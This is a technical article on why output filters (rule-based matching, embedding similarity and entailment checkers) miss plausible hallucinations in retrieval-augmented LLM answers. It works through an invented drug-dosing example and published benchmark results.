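# The limits of output filters against plausible hallucinations

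## What an output filter checks, and what counts as an error

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next and picks one of them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) points out that factual accuracy is not the direct goal of this process. The text is true only to the extent that the training data made the true continuation probable. Where the data did not, the model still produces a sentence, usually a fluent one, and the result is commonly called a hallucination.

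The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before the model writes anything, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that best match the question, called the retrieved context, to the model's prompt. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe this as an open-book setting: a model asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, because the database record of the case is in the prompt. They also found that three commercial legal research tools using retrieval each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of test queries. Those rates are for early 2024 products and are now out of date, but a model can still misread a passage or add to it.

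Many operators use an output filter, an automatic check between the model and the user that can block an answer, flag it or send it back. Software vendors often call it a guardrail. The filter contains a checker that scores the answer. The checker may be a fixed rule, a small model or a second language model.

### One question on its way to the user

Take an assistant that answers doctors' questions from a hospital's prescribing guidelines. (The drug, the guideline and the patients are all invented.) A doctor asks for the maximum dose for a patient with moderate kidney impairment, and the search returns this passage:

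> adults up to 40 mg a day; moderate kidney impairment up to 20 mg; never with drug B

The search ranks passages by shared keywords or by closeness of meaning, but neither method establishes whether a passage is the one that applies. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes that the documents at this stage can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete, badly ranked or planted by an adversary. Here the passage looks right, and the model reads it with the question and writes "up to 20 mg".

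AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a typical commercial check, part of Amazon's Bedrock service. It takes the source passage, the user's question and the model's answer, and returns one score for grounding and another for relevance. If the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan, the answer "London" should score low on grounding. The answer "The capital of the UK is London" should score high on grounding and low on relevance. The operator sets a minimum for each score, say 0.7, and the filter blocks any answer that scores below either minimum.

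NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, a manual page for the NeMo Guardrails library, describes a simpler check. The software gives a language model the evidence and the answer, and asks it to judge, yes or no, whether the evidence entails the answer, using only that evidence. It then turns the reply into a score and refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. NVIDIA's example prompt leaves out the user's question, so the check can miss an answer that matches the evidence but doesn't fit the question. If the model had told the doctor only "up to 40 mg", the passage would contain exactly that limit, for adults in general, and only the question would show that the doctor needed a different line.

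An answer that passes the filter goes to the user. When an answer fails, the operator has several options, most of which Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* describes for the company's own library. The software can withhold the answer, delete the sentences that a checker estimates to be hallucinated, or ask the model again with a note on which criterion the answer failed. It can also log the failure and still send the answer to the user. Asking again removes only the errors that the checker can detect, because the same checker tests the new answer.

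Microsoft offers a variant that corrects the answer. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The correction feature changes the answer to 4.5%, which matches the source but may not match the bank's rate on the day the customer asks. The corrected answer also omits the date, which would have warned the customer that the rate might have changed. Microsoft rightly advises operators to keep their sources accurate and up to date, since the check cannot do this for them.

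The remaining option is to have a person check the output. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) proposes a detector that halts the pipeline when it finds a confident, compounding error and sends the case to a human for approval. But human reviewers also miss errors. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), 58 of 60 outputs contained a fabrication before human review and 45 did afterwards. The reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the dropped qualifiers and plausible new claims.

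### Supported by the text, or true

Researchers who use the word "hallucination" disagree about what counts as an error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose context states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

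The word "hallucination" first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarization researchers extended it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. They later separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. As models became more capable, many writers began to use the word for anything fluent and false.

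Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation declare three things: a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can observe, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. The choice of reference affects whether a filter can catch every hallucination. If the reference is the retrieved passage, a perfect comparison of answer and passage finds them all by definition. But a doctor cares about a drug's actual safe dose, and if that is the reference, the same comparison may miss some hallucinations because the checker has only the passage.

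An answer is *grounded* if the retrieved context supports it, and *correct* if it is true and right for the case the user asked about. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for questions about places, labels each claim for both its source and its correctness. A test of correctness alone cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied information from one that ignored it and happened to be right. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which compares systems that answer from stored conversations, also treats groundedness and correctness as separate properties.

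All four combinations occur:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Context supports the answer** | "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", from a passage that states it | "The undue burden standard applies", from a real court opinion that describes a precedent since overruled |
| **Context does not support the answer** | "William Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*", from a biography that mentions only *Hamlet* | "The capital of Japan is London", from a passage that gives Tokyo |

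The example of the overruled precedent comes from tests by Magesh and colleagues. The tool Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real opinion that no court has overturned. But its answer relied on that opinion's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a user has to open the source, read it and assess its authority to find the fault. They note that in computer science, an answer is grounded if it adheres to the documents supplied, even if these are irrelevant or inaccurate. They count a legal answer as grounded only if it rests on the law that governs, so their groundedness figures are not comparable with those of most checkers.

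The Shakespeare example comes from Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. It shows the opposite mismatch, a good answer that a groundedness check ought to flag. The same thing happens inside longer answers. A common measure, which Commey takes from an evaluation framework called RAGAS, splits the answer into claims and computes

faithfulness = claims that the context supports / all claims in the answer.

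Commey applies this score to an answer about the side effects of aspirin. The retrieved text supports three of the four claims. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is true but absent from the text, so the score drops to 75%. The penalty is arguably still justified, because the user cannot verify the claim from the source and the model's memory may be wrong next time. But it is a penalty for missing support, so a low score does not prove that the answer contains a false claim. Answer length also affects the score. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, the gap in groundedness between systems narrowed substantially once the judge counted only the core claims of each answer.

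Vendors don't clearly separate agreement with a source from factual accuracy. NVIDIA's example prompt forbids external knowledge, yet NVIDIA says a "yes" means the response is "factually correct". AWS refers to answers that are factually accurate based on the source. A buyer who reads either phrase quickly will think the filter checks whether the response is true.

### Counting what a filter catches

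Suppose that a system gives 100 answers, and that somebody has established for each one whether the context supports it and whether it is correct. The numbers are invented:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Context supports the answer** | 72 | 8 |
| **Context does not support the answer** | 8 | 12 |

Now add a flawless groundedness checker, which flags all 20 unsupported answers and nothing else. Its *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers that the filter flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of good answers that it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The filter lets 80 answers through, of which 8 are wrong, so the *residual error rate* is 10%. Without the filter it was 20%. (Some authors call a flagged good answer a false positive, and others use that term for a bad answer that the checker accepted. It is worth finding out which before comparing two papers.)

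Most checkers produce a score, so their catch rate and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the checker scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random good one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The flawless groundedness checker flags only the wrong answer in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of such pairs and ties on another 42%, so its AUROC is 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75.

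If the tester had scored the same checker on whether it finds unsupported answers, the AUROC would have been 1. So a published AUROC means little unless the reader knows what the labels recorded. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) present *SIRIN*, a toolkit of hallucination detectors, and report an AUROC of 0.888 for the language model GPT-5.4-mini on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with expert annotations. The task is to find content that the supplied passages do not support, so the figure does not measure how well the model detects answers that are supported but wrong.

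The residual error rate also depends on something outside the filter, namely how often the model errs to begin with. If *e* is the share of wrong answers before filtering, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

If the same filter, with *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, receives 40 wrong answers in 100 instead of 20, it lets through 16 wrong answers and 54 good ones, and the residual error rate is 23%.

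Parchiev and colleagues attached their detectors to a system that answers questions from long stored conversations. Without the detectors, the system was right 62.4% of the time. When GPT-5.4-mini checked each answer against the retrieved evidence and the system withheld a fifth of its answers, accuracy among the rest rose to 68.8%. A perfect judge of correctness, withholding the same number, would have reached 78.0%. If the system withheld answers without rewriting any, these figures imply that the check caught about 34% of the wrong answers and withheld about 12% of the right ones. Adding a check before generation, on whether the retrieved evidence could answer the question at all, raised accuracy among delivered answers to 79.3%, with the system abstaining on 35.9% of questions. Out of 100 questions, that leaves about 51 with a right answer, 13 with a wrong one and 36 with none.

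The same experiment also shows a gap between groundedness and correctness. Before any filtering, 37.6% of answers were wrong, but only 20.2% were unfaithful to the evidence by a strict measure. So at least 17% of answers were wrong but did not fail that measure.

### Five bad answers to the dosing question

The invented guideline passage can produce errors of quite different kinds. Suppose the assistant gives one of these answers:

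1. "400 mg." The number appears nowhere in the passage.
2. "Kidney impairment needs no reduction." This contradicts the passage without using any number.
3. "Up to 40 mg." The number is in the passage, but it is the limit for adults in general.
4. "Up to 20 mg", when a newer guideline, which the search did not retrieve, sets the limit at 10 mg.
5. "Up to 20 mg" for a second patient with moderate kidney impairment, whose question mentions that he takes drug B. The answer leaves out the ban.

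Answers 4 and 5 are *context-consistent errors*, wrong or misleading answers whose individual statements are supported by the retrieved context, so a pure groundedness check passes them. They also have the same wording as the good answer. "Up to 20 mg" is right for the first patient under a guideline that is still current, so inspecting the answer alone could not separate the three cases.

Nobody has run filters on this example, so we can only reason from how each kind of check works about which of the five answers it should stop. The seriousness of an error doesn't determine how easy it is to spot. "400 mg" is twenty times the limit, and a pharmacist would probably query it. Answers 3 and 4 both allow the patient double the proper dose, but only answer 3 conflicts with the passage.

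## Rule-based filters for numbers, names and citations

The simplest checkers use fixed rules to extract the numbers, dates, names and references from an answer and look for each one in the retrieved context. The comparison uses no language model, so the result depends only on the two texts and the rules.

### Matching a value to its source

The strictest rule accepts a value only if the same string appears in the source. That rule fails on harmless differences such as "1,200" and "1200", so most software first converts numbers and dates to a standard form, and many tools also accept approximate matches. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write both kinds of comparison as formulas. A name scores 1 if it appears whole in the evidence, and otherwise gets a score between 0 and 1 for the words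 the two texts share. For numbers they use

numeric overlap = numbers found in both texts / numbers found in either text.

Approximate matching suits names, which have variant spellings, but it is dangerous for numbers. A common similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings. For "400 mg" and "40 mg" the score is 10/11, or about 0.91, so a filter that accepts anything above 0.9 would accept the two doses as a match despite the tenfold difference.

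A value can also appear in the source with a different meaning, so some tools check the label beside it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure in HALO, a set of safeguards from the software vendor FlowX.AI. In its worked example, a model extracts a total of €1,234.56 from a claim document. An exact match adds 0.30 to the score, a position next to a label such as "Total Due:" adds 0.40, and a valid currency format and a plausible range add 0.15 each. The correct total scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, only the format and range checks pass, and the score falls to 0.30. Further rules check that the line items add up to the total and that the invoice date comes before the due date.

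Under the same weights, a subtotal that the model reports as the total would score 0.60, because the string is in the document and only the label is wrong. Whether the filter stops it depends on the threshold.

### The right number in the wrong role

These rules reliably catch only the first of the five bad answers to the dosing question, because "400 mg" has no exact match in the passage. "Kidney impairment needs no reduction" contains no number, and the one term a rule could look up appears in the passage. Answers 4 and 5 both give "20 mg", which matches the passage.

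Numeric overlap can't distinguish answer 3, "up to 40 mg", from the right answer, because the passage contains both 40 and 20 and each answer scores 1/2. This is the case where a label check might help, but a guideline sentence, unlike an invoice, has no fixed layout. In "adults up to 40 mg a day; moderate kidney impairment up to 20 mg", two words separate the label "moderate kidney impairment" from the wrong dose before it and from the right dose after it, so a search for numbers near the label finds both. A rule that looks only to the right of the label would work here but fail on a guideline that puts the dose first.

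Real model outputs contain the same error. In one example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024), a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the passage. In another example, a news story reports that about 500 injured people had reached Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road. The model repeated the number correctly but wrongly said that a team had airlifted them.

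Jia and colleagues recognize that a hallucinated value can match retrieved text by accident, so they add a stability test. It repeats the comparison after removing the best-matching stretch of evidence, and again after stripping out capitals, punctuation, extra spaces and symbols. A match that depends on formatting should then fail. But "40 mg" would survive the formatting changes because it is in the passage, and removing the passage would weaken the match for "20 mg" just as much. Jia and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88 on RAGTruth, but these scores are for language models they fine-tuned on labels produced by the rules, so they don't show how well the rules work alone.

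An operator can write rules that draw on knowledge from outside the passage. A table of current maximum doses would stop answer 4, and a list of drug interactions, applied to the question as well as the answer, would stop answer 5. But someone has to keep both up to date, and they cover only the facts that someone thought to enter.

### The HALO test on RAGTruth

RAGTruth, on which Parchiev and colleagues also tested their detectors, is the usual benchmark for this kind of checker. Niu and colleagues had six language models from 2023 answer everyday questions from three web passages, write an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from its structured Yelp record and customer reviews, and summarize news articles. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated parts of each of the 17,790 responses. They agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination 91.8% of the time,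 and a third reviewer examined cases where they differed considerably.

RAGTruth's annotators labeled a statement as hallucinated if the source did not support it, even if it was probably true. They also applied the label when a response treated an empty field in a business record as a "no".

Răduță and colleagues ran the benchmark on a small public version they wrote, not on FlowX.AI's production software. This version combines exact matching, approximate matching and arithmetic into one grounding score. They don't list the label search among its signals. They chose the flagging threshold that maximized F1 on 15,090 training responses and applied it unchanged to 2,700 test responses, 900 for each task. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated) and recall (the catch rate).

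The AUROC over the whole test set was 0.640, compared with 0.627 for exact matching alone. The table gives the results by task. The counts of hallucinated responses, the false-alarm rates and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Hallucinated responses | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC | F1 | F1 if every response is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from structured records | 579 of 900 | 95% | 91% | 0.667 | 0.776 | 0.783 |
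| News summaries | 204 of 900 | 48% | 38% | 0.575 | 0.341 | 0.370 |
| Question answering | 160 of 900 | 91% | 76% | 0.569 | 0.338 | 0.302 |
| All | 943 of 2,700 | 84% | 64% | 0.640 | 0.556 | 0.518 |

On free text the rules are close to chance, as Răduță and colleagues acknowledge. On structured records the same rules have an F1 of 0.776, slightly lower than a filter would get by blocking every response, so the score doesn't support their claim that the rules are a strong detector there. With a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.952, the rules must have flagged about 843 of the 900 responses, or 94%. They caught 551 of the 579 hallucinated responses but also flagged about 292 of the 321 good ones. About half of the 57 or so responses they let through were hallucinated.

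The argument depends on 579 of the 900 responses being hallucinated, a count that Niu and colleagues do not print. But they report that GPT-4-turbo had 100% recall and 64.3% precision on the same responses, which is what flagging all of them would produce if 579 were hallucinated. A count of about 579 also follows from the precision and recall that Răduță and colleagues give for each task and for the whole set.

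The choice of F1 explains much of this. F1 gives no credit for passing a good answer, so flagging nearly every response yields a high score when most responses are bad. AUROC is a fairer measure of the rules, and their value of 0.667 shows a weak signal. A Llama-2-13B model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data caught 91% of the bad responses in this task, and its precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 28%.

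The results for the whole test set need even more caution, because the three tasks differ so much in how often the models hallucinated. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting RAGTruth results by task because each task may also contain artifacts absent from the others. Based on the counts above, a "detector" that ignored the text and flagged every business overview and nothing else would have an AUROC of about 0.72 over the whole set, well ahead of the rules. It would also beat the rules at abstention. Răduță and colleagues found that withholding the least-grounded half of the responses raised the share of good ones from 65.1% to 76.0%. Withholding all the business overviews would leave two thirds of the responses, 79.8% of them good.

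Răduță and colleagues also had two language models judge the same responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843. They reported the judges' scores only for the whole set, not for each task, but both judges scored far above the rules and above the 0.72 that comes from knowing the task.

When Răduță and colleagues averaged the rule and judge scores, the AUROC fell slightly, to 0.841 with Claude and 0.837 with GPT, even though rules and judges should make different mistakes. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, rose by about 0.01 in both cases. They reasonably conclude that a plain average lets the weaker signal dilute the stronger one, and suggest using learned weights or flagging an answer when either check fails. Flagging on either failure would need a much stricter threshold for the rules, because at the one they tested, the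 rules alone already flag 64% of the good responses, and adding a judge in this way cannot lower that share.

### Making the model declare its facts

Extraction from free text is error-prone, and one way around it is to have the model list the facts it used. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tests this on recommendations for credit cards. An optimization program selects the best cards for a customer's spending, and a language model explains the choice as a series of claims. With each claim the model must declare its type, the records it relies on, and the names and numbers it mentions. Four rules then check the declaration:

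1. Every cited record exists.
2. Every name is on the list of allowed names.
3. Every number matches an allowed string exactly.
4. The claim cites the right type of record, so that a claim about an annual fee, for instance, has to cite a record of when the fee pays for itself.

If a claim fails, the software can send the errors back to the model for one round of repair. Afterwards it deletes any claim that still fails. The table covers 150 explanations per model.

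| Model | Claims rejected before repair | Claims rejected after repair | Verified claims per explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

The improvement for Llama is within the margin of error. For both Llama and Sonnet, the better pass rate came with some loss of content, as the repaired explanations contained fewer verified claims than before. A second repair produced no clear gain for Sonnet.

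Gupta stresses that these rejection rates do not measure how often the models made false statements. After repair, at least 97% of the failing claims from each model broke the fourth rule, usually because the model had cited a real record of the wrong type. In 22 of 25 such rejections, a majority of three human raters agreed that the cited record did not reasonably support the claim.

The first three rules did worse when compared with human judgment. In a separate sample of 25 claims, all three raters accepted four that the software had rejected. It had rejected them mainly because it treats "2400.0" and "2400.00" as different numbers. All three raters also rejected one claim that the software had passed. Its text mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, but the model had declared no names or numbers, so the rules had nothing to check.

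This last case is the more serious problem for a filter, because the rules inspect the declaration while the customer reads the prose, and the model writes both. Even when the declaration is complete, a false claim can pass. The list of allowed numbers covers the whole recommendation, typically 80 to 110 strings, so a claim could attach one card's earnings to another card and still pass if it cited the right type of record. The rules also allow the integers 0 to 3 everywhere, so they would not catch a 2% reward described as 3%. Vagueness also raises the pass rate. GPT-4o-mini had more of its claims accepted when Gupta withheld the detailed records (26.1% against 19.7%), apparently because it then wrote claims with fewer names and numbers that could fail.

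### Checking that a cited work exists

In a retrieval system, a filter can check a citation simply by looking up whether the search returned the cited passage. Models seldom fail this test when they are given the list. Before repair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited one non-existent record in Gupta's 150 explanations, and GPT-4o-mini cited six. References to outside literature are harder to check because no single database lists every real work.

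*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries with 14 kinds of error, from invented identifiers to real papers with the wrong authors. The most basic check looks up the entry's DOI, the permanent identifier that most publishers give a paper. On the main public part of the benchmark, it caught 21.8% of the bad entries, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. The low catch rate is unsurprising because fewer than half of the genuine entries have a DOI, and the lookup checks only that the DOI leads somewhere, so an invented paper with a real DOI passes.

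A fuller check compares the title, authors and venue with several databases. *bibtex-updater*, a rule-based tool by Kim and colleagues, caught 82.0% at a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. They developed the tool alongside the benchmark's list of errors, so they treat its result as an upper bound.

Language models that could look entries up caught more bad entries than *bibtex-updater* but raised far more false alarms. With database access, GPT-5.1's catch rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled, to 43.1%, when it could call *bibtex-updater* as a tool. The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found no match, although every database lacks some real papers. Running *bibtex-updater* first and sending only the undecided entries to a language model worked much better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6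 in the second stage, this arrangement caught 99.0% of bad entries at a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, again as an upper bound.

The false-alarm rate matters because most citations are real. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of hallucinated citations at a scientific conference. Out of 1,000 citations, *bibtex-updater* would flag about 16 of the 20 hallucinated ones along with 50 real ones, so about one flag in four would be correct. GPT-5.1 with lookups would find 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag 468 real ones. A person has to check every flag, since each is in effect an accusation against an author.

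The ranking of the tools also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation, and conferences have not agreed on a definition. Some of the 14 error types are real works cited with a wrong detail, such as the venue. If flagging those entries counts as a false positive, *bibtex-updater* alone ranks above the two-stage version.

None of these tools checks whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it, so the real but misapplied court opinion from Lexis+ AI would pass them all.

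### What rules are good for

Rules take very little compute. On a single processor core, Gupta's four checks took about 9 microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims. The same answer and evidence also always produce the same verdict, which hosted language models don't guarantee. Kim and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, and for several models, rewording the prompt changed the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. When a check fails, the filter can also identify the offending value, which shows a reviewer where to look and gives the model something specific to correct.

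These advantages apply to a narrow class of errors, in which a value or reference does not appear in the source or a database. Rules are most useful where each value has a labelled place, as on an invoice, or where a missing match is nearly always an error. In the dosing assistant, a sensible rule would hold back any dose whose number and unit appear nowhere in the passage. It would stop "400 mg", but it would also stop "10 mg twice a day", a correct way to give 20 mg a day, unless it was written to multiply the dose by its frequency.

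## Small checker models that compare the answer with its source

A rule can find "40 mg" in the guideline passage, but it can't determine which patients the limit applies to. To check that, a filter needs a model that compares the meaning of the answer with that of the source. Many filters use a small model because running it on every answer takes little compute. The model outputs either a score for how similar the answer is to the source or the probability that the source supports the answer.

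### Cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content should get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (|*u*| × |*v*|),

where |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *u*'s numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Two lists that point in exactly the same direction score 1.

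A filter embeds the answer and every retrieved passage, then keeps the best match. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, writes the result as a measure of suspicion:

suspicion = 1 − highest cosine similarity between the answer and any passage.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that such scores rely on the assumption that a faithful output lies close to its sources in embedding space. This is reasonable for detecting answers on the wrong subject, but most real errors are on the right subject, and Sinha found that a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of them also flagged at least half of the good answers.

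Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why the score misses changes of meaning. Reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it faithfully replaces nearly every word. In Frias's test texts, an instruction and its reversal had about 72% of their words in common, and an instruction and its full paraphrase about 6%. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rate the reversal as the closer match.

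Frias also tested a filter from a working agent system. It compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because all of them scored above 0.83. One rewrite scored 0.96 even though it changed an instruction about participants with chest tightness from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug".

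Changed quantities were among the worst cases. On a separately written set of texts, a rewrite with a changed quantity was scored as more suspect than a faithful one in only 7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 13% when "must" became "should", 44% for negations and 47% for deleted conditions.

These are small samples from one project, and the filter compared instructions with each other, not answers with passages. Embeddings also contain more information about meaning than this result suggests. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding set-ups separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. An operator can't rely on this separation, because real answers vary in how closely they follow the source's wording.

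### The probability of entailment

An embedding model compresses each text before the two are compared. An entailment model processes the passage and the claim together, so it can relate "withhold" in one to "administer" in the other. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Most filters need only the entailment probability, since they should stop an unsupported claim whether or not the passage contradicts it.

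Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, define the task in the way that many current checkers share. A claim is faithful to a document if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to that document. The checker estimates

P(claim is faithful | document, claim).

The formula leaves out the user's question, as NVIDIA's example prompt does.

A model that reads the answer and its source together can still perform poorly. When Frias replaced the similarity score with an entailment model, the AUROC was 0.83 on the project's own texts but 0.53 on the separately written set. That set had only 40 texts, so the margin of error is wide, from 0.36 to 0.71. This result is weak evidence against entailment models in general, but it is a good reason to test one on texts its developer has never handled.

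### Splitting the answer into claims

Many checkers split a long answer into claims, as the faithfulness measure does, and score each claim against each passage. The filter then has to combine the scores. Suppose the dosing assistant retrieves the guideline and a leaflet on drug B, and writes: "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day. In moderate kidney impairment the limit is 20 mg. Drug B is safe to take alongside it." An entailment model might give these invented scores:

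| Claim | Guideline | Leaflet on drug B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults can take up to 40 mg a day | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| In moderate kidney impairment the limit is 20 mg | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Drug B is safe to take alongside it | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The mean of the last column is 0.66, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would send the answer to the doctor with the dangerous claim in it. The minimum is 0.04, which fails any sensible threshold. Raising the threshold for the mean to 0.7 would also stop this answer, but adding a fourth, correct claim with a score of 0.97 would lift the mean to 0.74 and let it through. The longer the answer, the less a single bad claim affects the mean.

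Sinha uses the minimum:

suspicion = 1 − (minimum over sentences of the maximum over passages of the entailment probability).

Some commercial products average the statements' scores instead. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) describe their company's check in *Deepchecks*. A small model picks out the factual statements in an answer, the software finds the most relevant passages for each, a second small model estimates whether those passages entail the statement, and an averaging method combines the scores. A buyer should ask how much one unsupported statement can lower the combined score.

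The drawback of the minimum is that false alarms accumulate. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two fast commercial checkers on individual claims. Each caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and passed about 89% of the supported ones. If a filter blocked any answer with a failed claim, and false alarms were independent, an answer with five supported claims would pass only 0.89⁵ = 56% of the time. False alarms within one answer are probably related, so the real loss should be smaller, but it will still grow with the answer's length.

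Taking the maximum over passages can also hide a contradiction. In the example, the guideline contradicts the claim about drug B, but the filter records only the slightly higher score from the leaflet. If the search had also returned an old guideline that allowed the combination, that passage alone would have given the claim a high score, and the filter would have passed the claim despite the explicit ban in the current guideline.

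### How splitting loses conditions

Splitting can also change what a claim means. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool splits this into facts, the first of which is simply that France has a population of 64.5 million. A source that includes the overseas departments would give a larger number, so a checker could reject this fragment even though the original sentence is true.

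The opposite error is worse for a filter. Suppose the dosing assistant writes, "In moderate kidney impairment, adults can take up to 40 mg a day." If the splitting step shortens this to "Adults can take up to 40 mg a day", the passage supports the shortened claim, and the checker can't catch the mistake about kidney impairment.

Keeping the conditions attached avoids this, but then one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger consider that unfair when grading a text. Their method stores the core fact and its conditions separately, so the checker can mark the year wrong without rejecting the population figure. The stricter rule is arguably right for a filter, since a dose stated with the wrong condition is incorrect.

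On 157 biographies, scores from the method that keeps conditions together and from the tool that splits everything both correlated with human ratings at 0.89 when the two used the same main language model. But the human ratings also counted small separate facts, so this test could show little benefit from keeping conditions together.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a test in which context missing from a claim matters only if adding it would change the verdict. The third dosing answer, "Up to 40 mg", fails this test because the guideline supports the claim as written but contradicts it once the question's condition is added.

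The table shows what to expect for all five answers, reasoning from how the scores work.

| Answer | Cosine similarity | Entailment, answer alone | Entailment, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "400 mg" | Probably passes | Caught | Caught |
| 2. "Kidney impairment needs no reduction" | Probably passes | Caught | Caught |
| 3. "Up to 40 mg" | Passes | May pass | Caught |
| 4. "Up to 20 mg", outdated guideline | Passes | Passes | Passes |
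| 5. "Up to 20 mg", patient takes drug B | Passes | Passes | Caught only if the claim mentions drug B |

One simple way to account for the question is to instruct the assistant to repeat the patient's condition in its answer, so that the claim is complete before it reaches the checker. Another is to use a checker that takes the question as input. *LettuceDetect* (2025) describes a small model that reads the context, question and answer as one text and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. The software joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a highlighted passage. This approach also avoids the splitting step, but the model still has to learn from its training examples that the question can change what an answer means.

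### Two commercial checks

Amazon Bedrock's grounding check also receives the question. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's fee list gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, and the model calls it the card's "transaction charge". AWS classes this answer as ungrounded, although the number is in the source. This error can be found without the question, because the answer itself names the wrong charge. AWS's manual doesn't make clear whether the grounding score would catch an answer of just "23.99%", which is wrong only as a reply to the question.

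The operator can set each threshold from 0 to 0.99, and AWS doesn't allow 1 because it would block everything. For relevance, the service processes a response in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any chunk is.

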